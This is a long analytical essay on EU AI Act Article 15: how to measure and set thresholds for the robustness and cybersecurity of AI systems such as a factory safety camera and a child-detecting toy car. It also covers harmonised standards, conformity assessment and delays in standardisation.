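If one laboratory reports 64 per cent and another 56 per cent for the same camera, a legal minimum of 60 per cent would pass the camera in the first laboratory and fail it in the second. This suggests that measurement has to come before any threshold. The argument has four steps:

1. A performance specification needs a quantity, a test that measures it and a threshold.
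2. Competent laboratories that test the same system must get the same result. Otherwise, whether a product passes depends on who tests it.
3. For the robustness and security of AI systems, laboratories often get different results.
4. A threshold written now would therefore be arbitrary or easy to game.

Shop scales show why the argument is attractive. EU law sets the largest error a scale may have, and an inspector checks the error by putting a known weight on the scale. A chain of calibrations links that weight to the kilogram, so inspectors in different countries should reach the same verdict. Nobody has a comparable reference attack for testing the factory camera.

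### Article 15(2) and the state of measurement

Article 15(2) of the EU AI Act reflects this gap. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", in cooperation with bodies such as metrology (measurement science) authorities. The related Recital 74 also mentions EU laws on weighing and measuring instruments.

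The Commission's duty is weak, because it only has to "encourage, as appropriate", and the paragraph sets no deadline. The paragraph also doesn't name cybersecurity, which is how the Act classifies resistance to crafted inputs, so a benchmark for the patterned jacket would have to fall under the "other" metrics. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) considered it uncertain whether anyone was developing the benchmarks. The duty to reach an "appropriate" level applies from its date whether or not anyone is developing them.

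Measurement specialists mostly agree that their field is immature. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, written for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Keller, Steed and Bergman write that many evaluators do not state precisely what they measured. Their open questions include how to distinguish worst-case performance from average reliability, and how well tests before release predict behaviour after it. *AI benchmarking* (2025), from the Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, summarises a review of about 110 studies, which found that many benchmarks do not measure what they are claimed to measure.

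Measurement institutes have started work on the problem. In *Metrological foundations for benchmarking the performance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), EURAMET, the association of European measurement institutes, asked for research proposals on quantifying the uncertainty of AI outputs. The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) scheduled the launch of a Centre for AI Measurement for 10 November 2026. The centre will develop repeatable and comparable test methods (NPL, *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*). That autumn it was still choosing its first problems, through a call for evidence that closed on 9 October (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*).

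These statements support the claim that laboratories cannot yet rely on one another's results, but they support the conclusion less strongly, because an immature method can still be good enough for some decisions. Much of the American and Commission work also concerns benchmarks for general-purpose models, which are harder to test than a camera with one task.

### A clause for the factory camera

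Suppose a committee ignores the argument and writes this requirement for the camera: "No more than 1% of attacks shall succeed."

A laboratory can work out how large a test it needs. If the true success rate were exactly 1 per cent, the probability of seeing no success in n independent trials would be 0.99ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 1 per cent, this probability must be at most 5 per cent:

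0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The camera therefore passes if it withstands all 299 attacks. The laboratory must run 473 attacks if the committee allows one to succeed, and 628 if it allows two.

Such a test often fails good products. A camera with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Even at 0.1 per cent, it would fail about one test in four. A camera exactly at the limit passes one test in twenty, so a maker who repeats the test 14 times and shows only the best result has an even chance of being able to show a pass.

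The clause also protects people less than it seems to, because an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To keep the risk over 100 attempts to 1 per cent, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.01 per cent. Showing that would take nearly 30,000 trials without a success.

A maker has easier ways to pass the test than improving the camera. If 10 patterns always fool the camera, the maker can add 990 plain jackets to the test, count them all as attacks and report a success rate of 1 per cent. The maker can also set the camera to report a person all the time, in which case no attack would succeed but the press would never run.

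Even an honest laboratory would not know what to count as a successful attack. The camera processes more than fifty images in the nearly two seconds a person takes to reach the press. If the model misses the person in one of them, the press can still stop in time. One laboratory might count that missed image as a success for the attacker, while another might count only cases where the press keeps moving.

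### The clause rewritten

A version that a laboratory could use might read as follows. All its figures are invented.

> The laboratory tests the version and hardware on sale, connected to the press. It draws 299 combinations of person, walking route and lighting at random from a published list. For each combination, the attacker starts afresh, has no copy of the model, and tries up to 100 patterns on a jacket. A named program designs the patterns within a fixed computing budget. An attack succeeds if the press is still moving when the person reaches the marked line. No attack may succeed. In 100 hours with nobody near, the camera may stop the press at most five times. The maker registers each test in advance, and a failed test counts. The result expires after retraining or one year.

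If a camera passes, the laboratory can claim with 95 per cent confidence that this attacker can defeat it within 100 patterns for fewer than 1 per cent of the combinations on the list. The claim doesn't assume that the 100 attempts are independent, because the laboratory counts combinations rather than patterns. It covers only the people, routes and lamps on the list.

The committee had to fix all of these choices:

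| Choice | First draft | Rewritten clause |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | Open | Version and hardware on sale, with the press |
| Successful attack | Open | Press still moving when the person reaches the line |
| Kind of attack | Any | Patterns on a jacket |
| Attacker's knowledge | Open | No copy of the model |
| Source of the patterns | Open | Named program, fixed computing budget |
| Number of attempts | Open | Up to 100 per combination |
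| Conditions | Open | Random draw from a published list |
| Unit that the limit applies to | Attacks | Combinations |
| Limit | 1% | 1% |
| Confidence | Open | 95% |
| Sample size and permitted failures | Open | 299 and none |
| False stops | Open | At most five in 100 hours |
| Repeated tests | Open | Registered in advance, failures count |
| Validity | Open | Until retraining, at most one year |

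*Lost in Vagueness* raises two questions, "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". In the rewritten clause, the answers are the stopping of the press and patterns on a jacket. Other answers would also be reasonable. NIST's public catalogue, *AI Metrics and Measurement Methods*, includes a metric for the share of randomly sampled viewpoints from which a model gives the answer the attacker wants. A committee that chose this metric would count camera angles instead of combinations and might need a different limit.

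The test takes a long time. To pass, a camera has to withstand 29,900 walks, which take about 500 hours at one a minute, though a dummy on rails could perform most of them. Regulators of general-purpose models have a similar problem. The Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026) notes that deciding how much testing is enough "is not straightforward".

Better laboratory methods can't settle every entry in the table. The position of the line depends on how fast the press stops, and the 1 per cent limit depends on how much risk to workers is tolerable. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues make this point about accuracy, identifying four choices that are partly technical and partly about values: which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data to test on, and where to set the threshold. In their example, software that replaces a dermatologist's skin cancer check-ups has to outperform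 dermatologists, while software that only supplements visits to a family doctor may not need to be as good.

A threshold can be arbitrary because nobody can measure it reliably, or because nobody has justified the number. Agreement between laboratories solves only the first problem.

The most difficult choice is where the patterns come from. If the clause names a program to generate them, different laboratories should get similar results, but makers will train their cameras against that program. If skilled testers design their own patterns, the test is more realistic, but the result depends on their skill, as the retesting studies showed. A committee could use both, setting a pass mark for the program's patterns and publishing the result for the testers' patterns without one.

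### Thresholds that came before the test

Some people argue that a binding threshold can be set before laboratories agree on how to measure performance, because the threshold gives industry and regulators a reason to develop the measurement. Car safety provides a well-documented test of this view in the Sixth Circuit's *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972).

The case concerned a US safety standard that would have required "passive" protection in all new cars by August 1975. Passive devices, such as airbags, work without any action by the occupant. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wanted them because few people wore seat belts. Its standard set injury limits, measured with test dummies, for crashes that included a head-on crash into a barrier at 30 miles an hour. Chrysler, Ford and other carmakers challenged it.

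The carmakers argued that the agency could require only technology that already existed. The court held instead that a safety standard may force manufacturers to develop something new. But it read the statute's requirement of "objective terms" to mean that a test must give identical results under identical conditions. The dummy did not meet this requirement because its specification allowed the neck to be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the forces measured in the head, and left the construction of the head and chest similarly loose.

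NHTSA had admitted that the specification was incomplete. It promised not to penalise a manufacturer that had tested properly if the agency got a different result because of the dummies. The court called this promise illusory, because the agency itself would judge what had caused the difference. The court struck out the dummy specification and told the agency to delay the passive-restraint requirement until a reasonable time after it had issued a better specification.

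The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had warned that this would allow "the tail to wag the dog". Judge Miller, who dissented in part, thought it was enough for a standard to be measurable. He saw nothing in the statute that stopped the agency from making carmakers help develop the test, and objected that the ruling would indefinitely postpone a device likely to save lives.

Both sides could cite later events in their support. The threshold did push work on measurement forward. After the ruling, Transportation Secretary Claude Brinegar wrote to a senator that the agency had focused mainly on the dummy and had already proposed a new specification. But the delay was long. In June 1976, according to the Department of Transportation (1976), full passive protection was still only one of three options open to manufacturers. A later order required passive restraints in stages, and the D.C.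 Circuit (1979), another appeals court, upheld it. Some challengers in that case complained that the government was moving too slowly.

A repeatable test was not enough either, because two laboratories could get the same results with a dummy that represented an average man without measuring the risk to a child. Airbags that met the standard injured some people, particularly small women and young children. To reduce these injuries, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* added new tests and injury limits in 2000 and required dummies in different sizes instead of only the average man.

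Companies can game a test even when its measurement is agreed. Regulators had settled which pollutants to measure in car exhaust, how to test for them and what limits to set years before Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and turned pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring cars on ordinary roads, so a fixed test is safer to rely on when somebody also checks products in use.

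The history supports announcing a threshold early, so that industry and laboratories have a target, and penalising manufacturers only once the test is repeatable. The carmakers' objection was a fair argument against earlier penalties, since a company should be able to find out whether its product is legal, but a weaker argument against setting any target at all.

It's less clear where today's industry and consumer groups stand on thresholds for AI. The 2026 dispute between DIGITALEUROPE and BEUC was about which law should contain the AI requirements, so it doesn't show whether either would accept a limit on successful attacks. Their interests may not exactly match those of 1972. For example, a large manufacturer could welcome a fixed limit that smaller competitors can't afford to test for.

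### Careful process in place of a number

Another reply is that no performance specification is needed. If makers analyse the threats, choose their data carefully, test the system and correct the faults they find, the products should be good enough without a common limit. Few people defend this view outright, but many standards follow it. IEC 61508 takes a similar approach to software, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standard on accuracy to concentrate on procedure. They add that uniform thresholds "cannot work" across uses as varied as those the AI Act covers.

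They are right about uniform thresholds, but the clause above covers only one kind of camera at one kind of machine. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) would keep thresholds out of the general standards and put them in sector "profiles". A profile for clinical software, for example, could set the minimum share of sick patients the software must detect.

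Without a threshold, a careful process can lead to very different products. Suppose two makers follow the same procedure and document everything. One finds that attackers defeat its camera for 0.5 per cent of the combinations, and the other finds 20 per cent. Each explains why it considers its figure acceptable. A purely procedural standard would treat them alike, and the buyer might never see the figures.

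Procedural requirements are still the best place to start, provided they include the same measurement for everyone. A standard could require every camera maker to run the rewritten test and publish the result, without setting a pass mark. After two or three years, the committee would know what good cameras achieve and how much results vary between laboratories. Similarly, NHTSA has published crash ratings since the late 1970s without requiring manufacturers to reach a particular rating.

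Bisconti and Galisai also suggest staged release where nobody knows the right threshold. The provider first allows limited use with safeguards, watches for signs of harm and then expands use. The factory could begin by keeping a light curtain as a backup to the camera and counting the people the camera missed. This would work well for steam and bad light, which occur without anyone causing them deliberately. It would reveal little about attacks, because a first year without incidents may only mean that nobody has tried one.

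### "State of the art" as a moving threshold

The AI Act uses a different kind of threshold, the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which providers must take into account. The European Commission asked for standards that reflect the state of the art, and CEN-CENELEC use the same words for the aim of prEN 18282. Under this approach a threshold is still necessary, but it does not have to be a fixed number. The required level rises as cameras improve, without any change to the law.

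A threshold that moves with the state of the art needs comparable measurements as much as a fixed one does, because somebody has to measure the state of the art. If three makers report attack success rates of 1, 3 and 8 per cent, each after a different attack, the figures don't show which camera is best. The maker reporting 1 per cent may have tried the weakest attack.

A laboratory can test the new camera alongside a reference camera, with the same attack and the same staff. Suppose one laboratory finds failure rates of 4 per cent for the new camera and 8 per cent for the reference, while a more skilful laboratory finds 10 and 20 per cent. Both find that the new camera fails half as often, so in either laboratory it would meet a requirement to do at least as well as the reference. This won't always work, because giving the attacker more attempts can reverse which camera does better, as it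 did with the invented cameras A and B.

The best available camera could also meet a relative threshold without being safe. If attackers can defeat every camera on the market one time in five, even a state-of-the-art camera protects somebody's hands poorly. If a new attack makes every camera perform worse, a threshold based on current performance falls just as the danger increases. For a press, the committee would need a fixed minimum as well. If no camera reached it, makers would have to use a light curtain.

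### Criteria that providers set themselves

The remaining reply is that providers don't all need the same thresholds. Each provider knows its product and can set its own limit, justify it and prove that the system meets it. Much of the AI Act works this way. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined beforehand. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 has the user set every threshold, and the short clause on acceptance criteria in prEN 18282 probably leaves much to the provider too.

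Researchers who turn the Act into checklists face the same problem. For recruitment software, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) asks the provider which numerical threshold corresponds to an appropriate level of robustness, and which thresholds indicate appropriate cybersecurity. These questions are useful because they make the provider at least think about a number, but the checklist doesn't supply the answers.

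*Governance-as-Code* (2026) tries to stop providers from choosing a convenient number. It calculates the pass rate for robustness as

required rate = max(floor, claimed rate − tolerated drop)

The provider states the claimed rate in its technical documentation and declares how large a drop from it would be tolerable. The floor, or minimum rate, comes from an external source such as a published benchmark or a harmonised standard. If the floor is 95 per cent, a camera maker that claims 98 per cent and tolerates a drop of 2 points has to reach 96 per cent. A maker that claims 90 per cent to make the test easier still has to reach 95 per cent.

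The formula lets an auditor check the provider's choices, but the subjectivity is, in the paper's words, "surfaced and made auditable, not eliminated". Protection against low claims depends entirely on the floor. If no suitable benchmark or harmonised standard exists, the provider has to find a floor itself, and the maker that claims 90 per cent can argue for a floor of 85.

A declared figure can still have practical force. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, points out that once a provider puts a metric and a score in the instructions for use, authorities can test the system against them. Article 13 of the Act also requires the instructions to cover the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested. So a maker that advertises that its camera resists 99 per cent of attacks takes a risk, because an authority's laboratory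 might find that it resists only 80 per cent. The maker could reply that the authority used a stronger attack, and both figures might be accurate. Providers can therefore set their own criteria without an agreed threshold, but anyone else who wants to check the result needs an agreed test.

### How much agreement a threshold needs

The usual difference between laboratories only has to be known and small compared with the distance to the limit. Requiring "the same result" is stricter than necessary, and even hardness tests don't meet that requirement. Suppose several laboratories test one camera and their results range from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent, a factor of three. If that spread is typical, a camera that scores 0.3 per cent in one laboratory is fairly unlikely to fail a limit of 1 per cent in another, because three times 0.3 is still below 1. A result of 0.8 per cent would leave real doubt,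 and the committee could require a second test.

Bisconti and Galisai similarly propose defining reproducibility as stable measured properties rather than identical outputs, because AI systems can give slightly different outputs each time they run. Laboratories would report how much their results vary between runs and between machines. A committee can't say how wide the margin should be for attacks on cameras until laboratories have run a trial to compare their results. That is a much smaller task than perfecting the science of AI measurement, and a few laboratories with the same camera could probably complete it within a year.

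The argument for waiting is also much weaker for accidents than for attacks. A committee can specify the brightness of the light, the amount of dust on the lens and the speed of the test dummy, and laboratories already have calibrated instruments to measure them. Only an attacker can learn from previous attempts or exploit a loophole in the test. A limit on how often a system misses people in poor light could therefore come well before a limit for people wearing jackets patterned to evade detection, as the American braking rule suggests.

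Measurement institutes can help with the tests but are unlikely to choose the limits. NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* offers methods for quantifying uncertainty, standard data sets and agreed metrics. It says that continuing assessment of products is probably outside the institutes' remit, and acknowledges that their scientific thoroughness makes it hard to keep up with AI. Even with a perfect test, machine-safety experts and regulators would have to decide how often a press may fail to stop for a person in a patterned jacket.

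## What a missing standard changes in law

If experts and regulators agreed on such a limit, a committee could write it into a harmonised standard. The standard would still be voluntary, but following it would strengthen a provider's legal position once the European Commission had cited it in the Official Journal. By early December 2026 the Commission had cited only one standard for the AI Act, and it concerns how companies organise their work rather than how well their systems perform.

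### How a standard gains legal effect

Before citing a standard, the Commission compares it with the Act and with its own standardisation request. Once the standard is cited, Article 40 of the Act gives providers that follow it a presumption of conformity, but only for the requirements that the standard covers. A provider that follows a standard on logging, for example, gets no presumption about cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) requires each harmonised standard to contain an "Annex Z", which matches its clauses to the articles of the Act and lists any relevant requirements it leaves out.

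Manufacturers who rely on cited standards are presumed compliant, but an authority can rebut that presumption, and Article 82 lets it act against a compliant system that still presents a risk. The European Commission's phrase "automatically deemed compliant", in its reply to the Ombudsman, is therefore slightly too strong. Member states and the European Parliament can also object to a cited standard, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

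Citation also affects access to the text. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but considers them part of EU law only once it has cited them.

### Complying without a cited standard

The provider of a program that ranks job applications must meet Article 15 whether or not a standard exists. Without one, the provider has to decide how to test the program with hidden instructions and how often those instructions may succeed, and justify both choices in the technical documentation. ISO/IEC 27090 or ETSI's standard can help it plan the work, but an authority can still find the test too weak or the success rate too high. If the provider had followed a cited standard, the authority would first have to explain why that was not enough.

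A missing standard can also change who carries out the conformity assessment:

| Product | Assessor if the provider has applied cited standards for every requirement | Assessor if the cybersecurity standard is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Program that ranks job applications | Provider | Provider |
| Scan software | Notified body | Notified body |
| Remote face recognition | Provider or notified body, as the provider chooses | Notified body |
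| Toy with an AI safety component | Manufacturer, if toy law allows it | Notified body |

Article 43(1), which covers the biometric systems in Annex III, sets the rule for face recognition. Article 43(3) sets the rule for the toy, which can apply even to a manufacturer that has followed every available standard.

### A toy car that stops for children

Suppose a company sells an electric ride-on car for small children. A camera and a trained model stop the car when another child is in front of it. Under the EU's 2009 toy directive, which a new regulation will replace, the company does its own assessment of the toy if it has applied harmonised standards covering all the relevant safety requirements. If those standards don't exist, or the company has applied only part of them, a notified body must examine a specimen of the toy.

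The model is a safety component, but it is high-risk only if the toy car also needs outside assessment. A toy that its manufacturer is allowed to assess does not obviously meet that condition. Recital 20 of the European Union's 2026 amendment suggests that it can, because the recital keeps the self-assessment option open for products that contain a high-risk system. That would be unnecessary if the option itself took those products out of the high-risk class. On this reading, Article 15 applies to the toy car from 2 August 2028.

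Article 43(3) then adds a condition. The company may continue to assess the car itself only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications "covering all requirements" in Section 2 of Chapter III, which contains Articles 8 to 15. The position in early December 2026 was as follows:

| Requirement | European standard | Cited? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | No |
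| Data (Article 10) | Requested | No |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | No separate standard requested | – |
| Logging (Article 12) | prEN 18229-1, publication planned for May 2027 | No |
| Transparency (Article 13) | prEN 18229-2 | No |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | prEN 18229-3 | No |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | prEN 18229-4 | No |
| Robustness (Article 15) | prEN 18229-5 | No |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282, publication planned for January 2027 | No |

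Suppose that by August 2028 the Commission has cited all of these except the one on cybersecurity. The company follows every cited standard, along with the usual toy standards on small parts, flammability and electrical safety. It still has to go to a notified body, because one requirement has no cited standard. The notified body apparently examines the whole toy, including the parts covered by standards the company has followed.

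The notified body has no cited cybersecurity standard either. It has to decide for itself whether the camera resists patterned clothing well enough, so two notified bodies could reach different verdicts on the same car. The outside check may still find mistakes the company missed, but it doesn't supply the required level of performance that a standard would set.

The 2026 amendment does not seem to protect the company's choice of procedure, though the company might argue that it does. The amended paragraph adds that a product's high-risk classification does not affect that choice, and that manufacturers need not choose outside assessment "only because" the product contains a high-risk safety component. But the same subparagraph still contains the condition about covering all requirements. The two rules are consistent if the missing standard, rather than the classification, removes the choice,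 which seems the better reading.

Even a published cybersecurity standard might not cover every requirement. Article 15(5) covers every vulnerability that an unauthorised person could exploit, while prEN 18282 covers only AI-specific security. If the standard's Annex Z shows that part of Article 15(5) remains uncovered, or the Commission cites the standard with a restriction, the company may still face requirements that no standard covers. The rule that treats some products as compliant if they meet the Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't help, because Article 43(3) depends on which standards or specifications the manufacturer has applied.

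The change could also cause delays. Notified bodies for toys can assess the AI requirements if the authorities have already checked their independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If few apply, toy makers who never needed a notified body before may have to wait for one.

Fewer products are at risk than before July 2026, because machinery is no longer in Section A and because, under a new Article 6(1c), outside assessments do not count if they are required solely for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference.

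### Common specifications, joint standards and machinery

Under Article 41, the Commission can fill a gap by writing "common specifications" itself. These create the same presumption as a cited standard and satisfy Article 43(3). A provider that doesn't follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, so they are harder to depart from than a standard.

The Commission can adopt common specifications only if the standards bodies have refused its request, missed the deadline, or delivered standards that don't comply with the request or don't adequately address fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard that covers the requirement, and the Commission must not expect to cite one within a reasonable period. CEN and CENELEC have missed the deadline for cybersecurity, but publication of prEN 18282 is planned for January 2027, so it is hard to argue that no standard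 is coming. The case for common specifications is stronger for robustness, where the work is further behind.

The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications "at this stage". It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate, and it might publish guidance in the meantime. Guidance could help the toy company design its tests, but it would not let the company do its own assessment of the car, because Article 43(3) accepts only harmonised standards and common specifications. Like the committees, the Commission has no agreed test on which to base a limit for successful attacks.

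The 2026 amendment also requires the Commission, under Article 40(2), to ask the standards bodies "without undue delay" for documents that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and a sector law together. For the toy car, one document could combine the tests for brakes and batteries with those for the camera. According to the recitals, these documents should build on standards already cited under the AI Act and the sector law, so they will probably come too late to fill the first gaps. They don't all have to be harmonised standards, and only harmonised standards can create a presumption of conformity.

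The temporary rule that lets the factory camera's maker rely on AI Act standards also covers common specifications. The rule helps only once such standards or specifications exist. The amendment also leaves open whether they count where the Machinery Regulation makes self-assessment conditional on harmonised standards.

### Two missed deadlines

The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. On 23 June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that reflected the final text of the Act. The new deadline was 31 August 2025, ten weeks later, and CEN and CENELEC missed that too.

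The European Commission says more time is needed because the matters involved are "technically complex and novel". Its request covers ten topics, with separate standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but requires few performance levels. The accuracy standards must require providers to select, declare and measure their own metrics and levels, and must define metrics and levels for particular kinds of system only "where justified". The robustness and cybersecurity standards must cover everything in Article 15(4) and (5), which contain no figures.

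The request calls for test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, but it also allows specifications based on processes. A standard could therefore satisfy the request without limiting errors or successful attacks. The checklist for the Commission's final review is stricter in that requirements should concern the product's design and properties rather than the company's competence or resources. In February 2025 about a dozen officials used it to review all the drafts, and one of the main problems they found was the level of detail of the technical requirements.

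In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to let standards skip the final vote after a positive enquiry. They also asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, but the planned publication dates for the standards on cybersecurity and logging are both later.

The 2025 request expires on 28 February 2027, three months before the logging standard is due to be published. A harmonised standard must be based on a Commission request, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace the request again.

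### The first citation, EN 18286

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. No further citation for the Act was known by early December.

The standard covers quality management systems for organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector. It supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management and reporting serious incidents. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says the standard also covers risk management and cybersecurity measures, and that it contains "practical processes which can be verified". The standard sets no level of robustness or security, so the toy company can't use it to determine how many children the camera may miss.

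EN 18286, the quality management standard, gives providers a detailed framework for a large part of their duties. It does little for the toy company's right to assess its own car, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says "This standard changes everything". The standard covers Article 17, which is in Section 3 of Chapter III, while Article 43(3) requires coverage of Section 2. It may help with technical documentation, which the Commission particularly wanted it to cover.

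The standard's legal effect is also slightly unclear. For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) attaches the presumption of conformity to the requirements in Section 2, which do not include Article 17. The 2026 amendment refers to a presumption covering Sections 2 and 3, so the legislators evidently thought such a presumption was possible. Authorities are unlikely to raise this issue against a provider that has followed the standard.

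### Why the dates moved

The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. According to Recital 40, this was because standards, common specifications, other guidance and the national authorities were late, and keeping the original timetable risked a significant and unjustified increase in costs.

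In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the duties to its confirmation that support such as standards was available, with the new dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Companies therefore know when the duties begin, but the duties will begin even if standards are still missing.

The Commission cited EN 18286 three months after its adoption, so it could cite prEN 18282 around April 2027 if CEN and CENELEC publish that standard on time. EN 18286 took about eleven months to go from the start of its enquiry to citation. At that pace, the robustness standard would have to enter its enquiry by about January 2027 to help recruitment software providers in December of that year, and by September 2027 to help toy makers. Germany's catalogue still shows no draft of it, so the lack of a robustness standard may delay the toy company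 for longer than the lack of a cybersecurity standard.

The company can avoid the problem for a while if it lawfully sells the first car of a given model before 2 August 2028. It can then keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives it a reason to launch early and then avoid changing the product. It is unclear when retraining the camera's AI model would count as a significant change, so the company might hesitate to make an update that would help the camera recognise more children.

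### Speed, experts and secrecy

Critics complain that the standards are late and that the process leaves out too many people. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. The October 2025 measures were a response to this pressure, but a small drafting group and a skipped vote leave fewer chances to correct a text. CEN and CENELEC reply that they consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests. The working groups still see each draft before the public enquiry.

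The complaint about secrecy and the mix of experts reached the Ombudsman in July 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that cited standards are part of EU law, so the public should know who writes them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the minutes and working documents to the public. It also wanted a better balance of interests, with rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

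The European Ombudsman noted in *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. Setting a limit on how often the toy car may fail to stop is one of those discretionary choices.

The Commission replied that drafts have no legal effect before citation, so the court's ruling on access does not cover them, and that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also said that its conflict-of-interest rules would exclude AI companies whose expertise the committees need. On the balance of interests, it cited the 2025 questionnaire about the experts' backgrounds. It also cited EU funding, which averages €1.37 million a year for the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 for the trade union confederation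 ETUC, across all their standards work.

In an annex to that reply, CEN and CENELEC point out that their internal rules keep working documents within the bodies cooperating in the work, but that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. For AI, they have gone further than usual, with a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. When participants use information from outside the official minutes, the code of conduct also forbids them to reveal who else took part, or whom those people work for, unless the people concerned agree.

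The Commission has a fair point about expertise, since a committee without AI developers would write poor tests. But publishing the names of experts' employers would not exclude them. The point about drafts is legally sound but less convincing in practice, because the committee has made most of the important choices by the time the Commission cites a standard.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced this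 request on 27 November.

The Commission may soon have stronger means. It has proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation. OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, welcomed the proposal in October (Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). Parliament and the Council could use the regulation to require the standards bodies to publish experts' affiliations, though this would probably come too late for the first set of AI standards.
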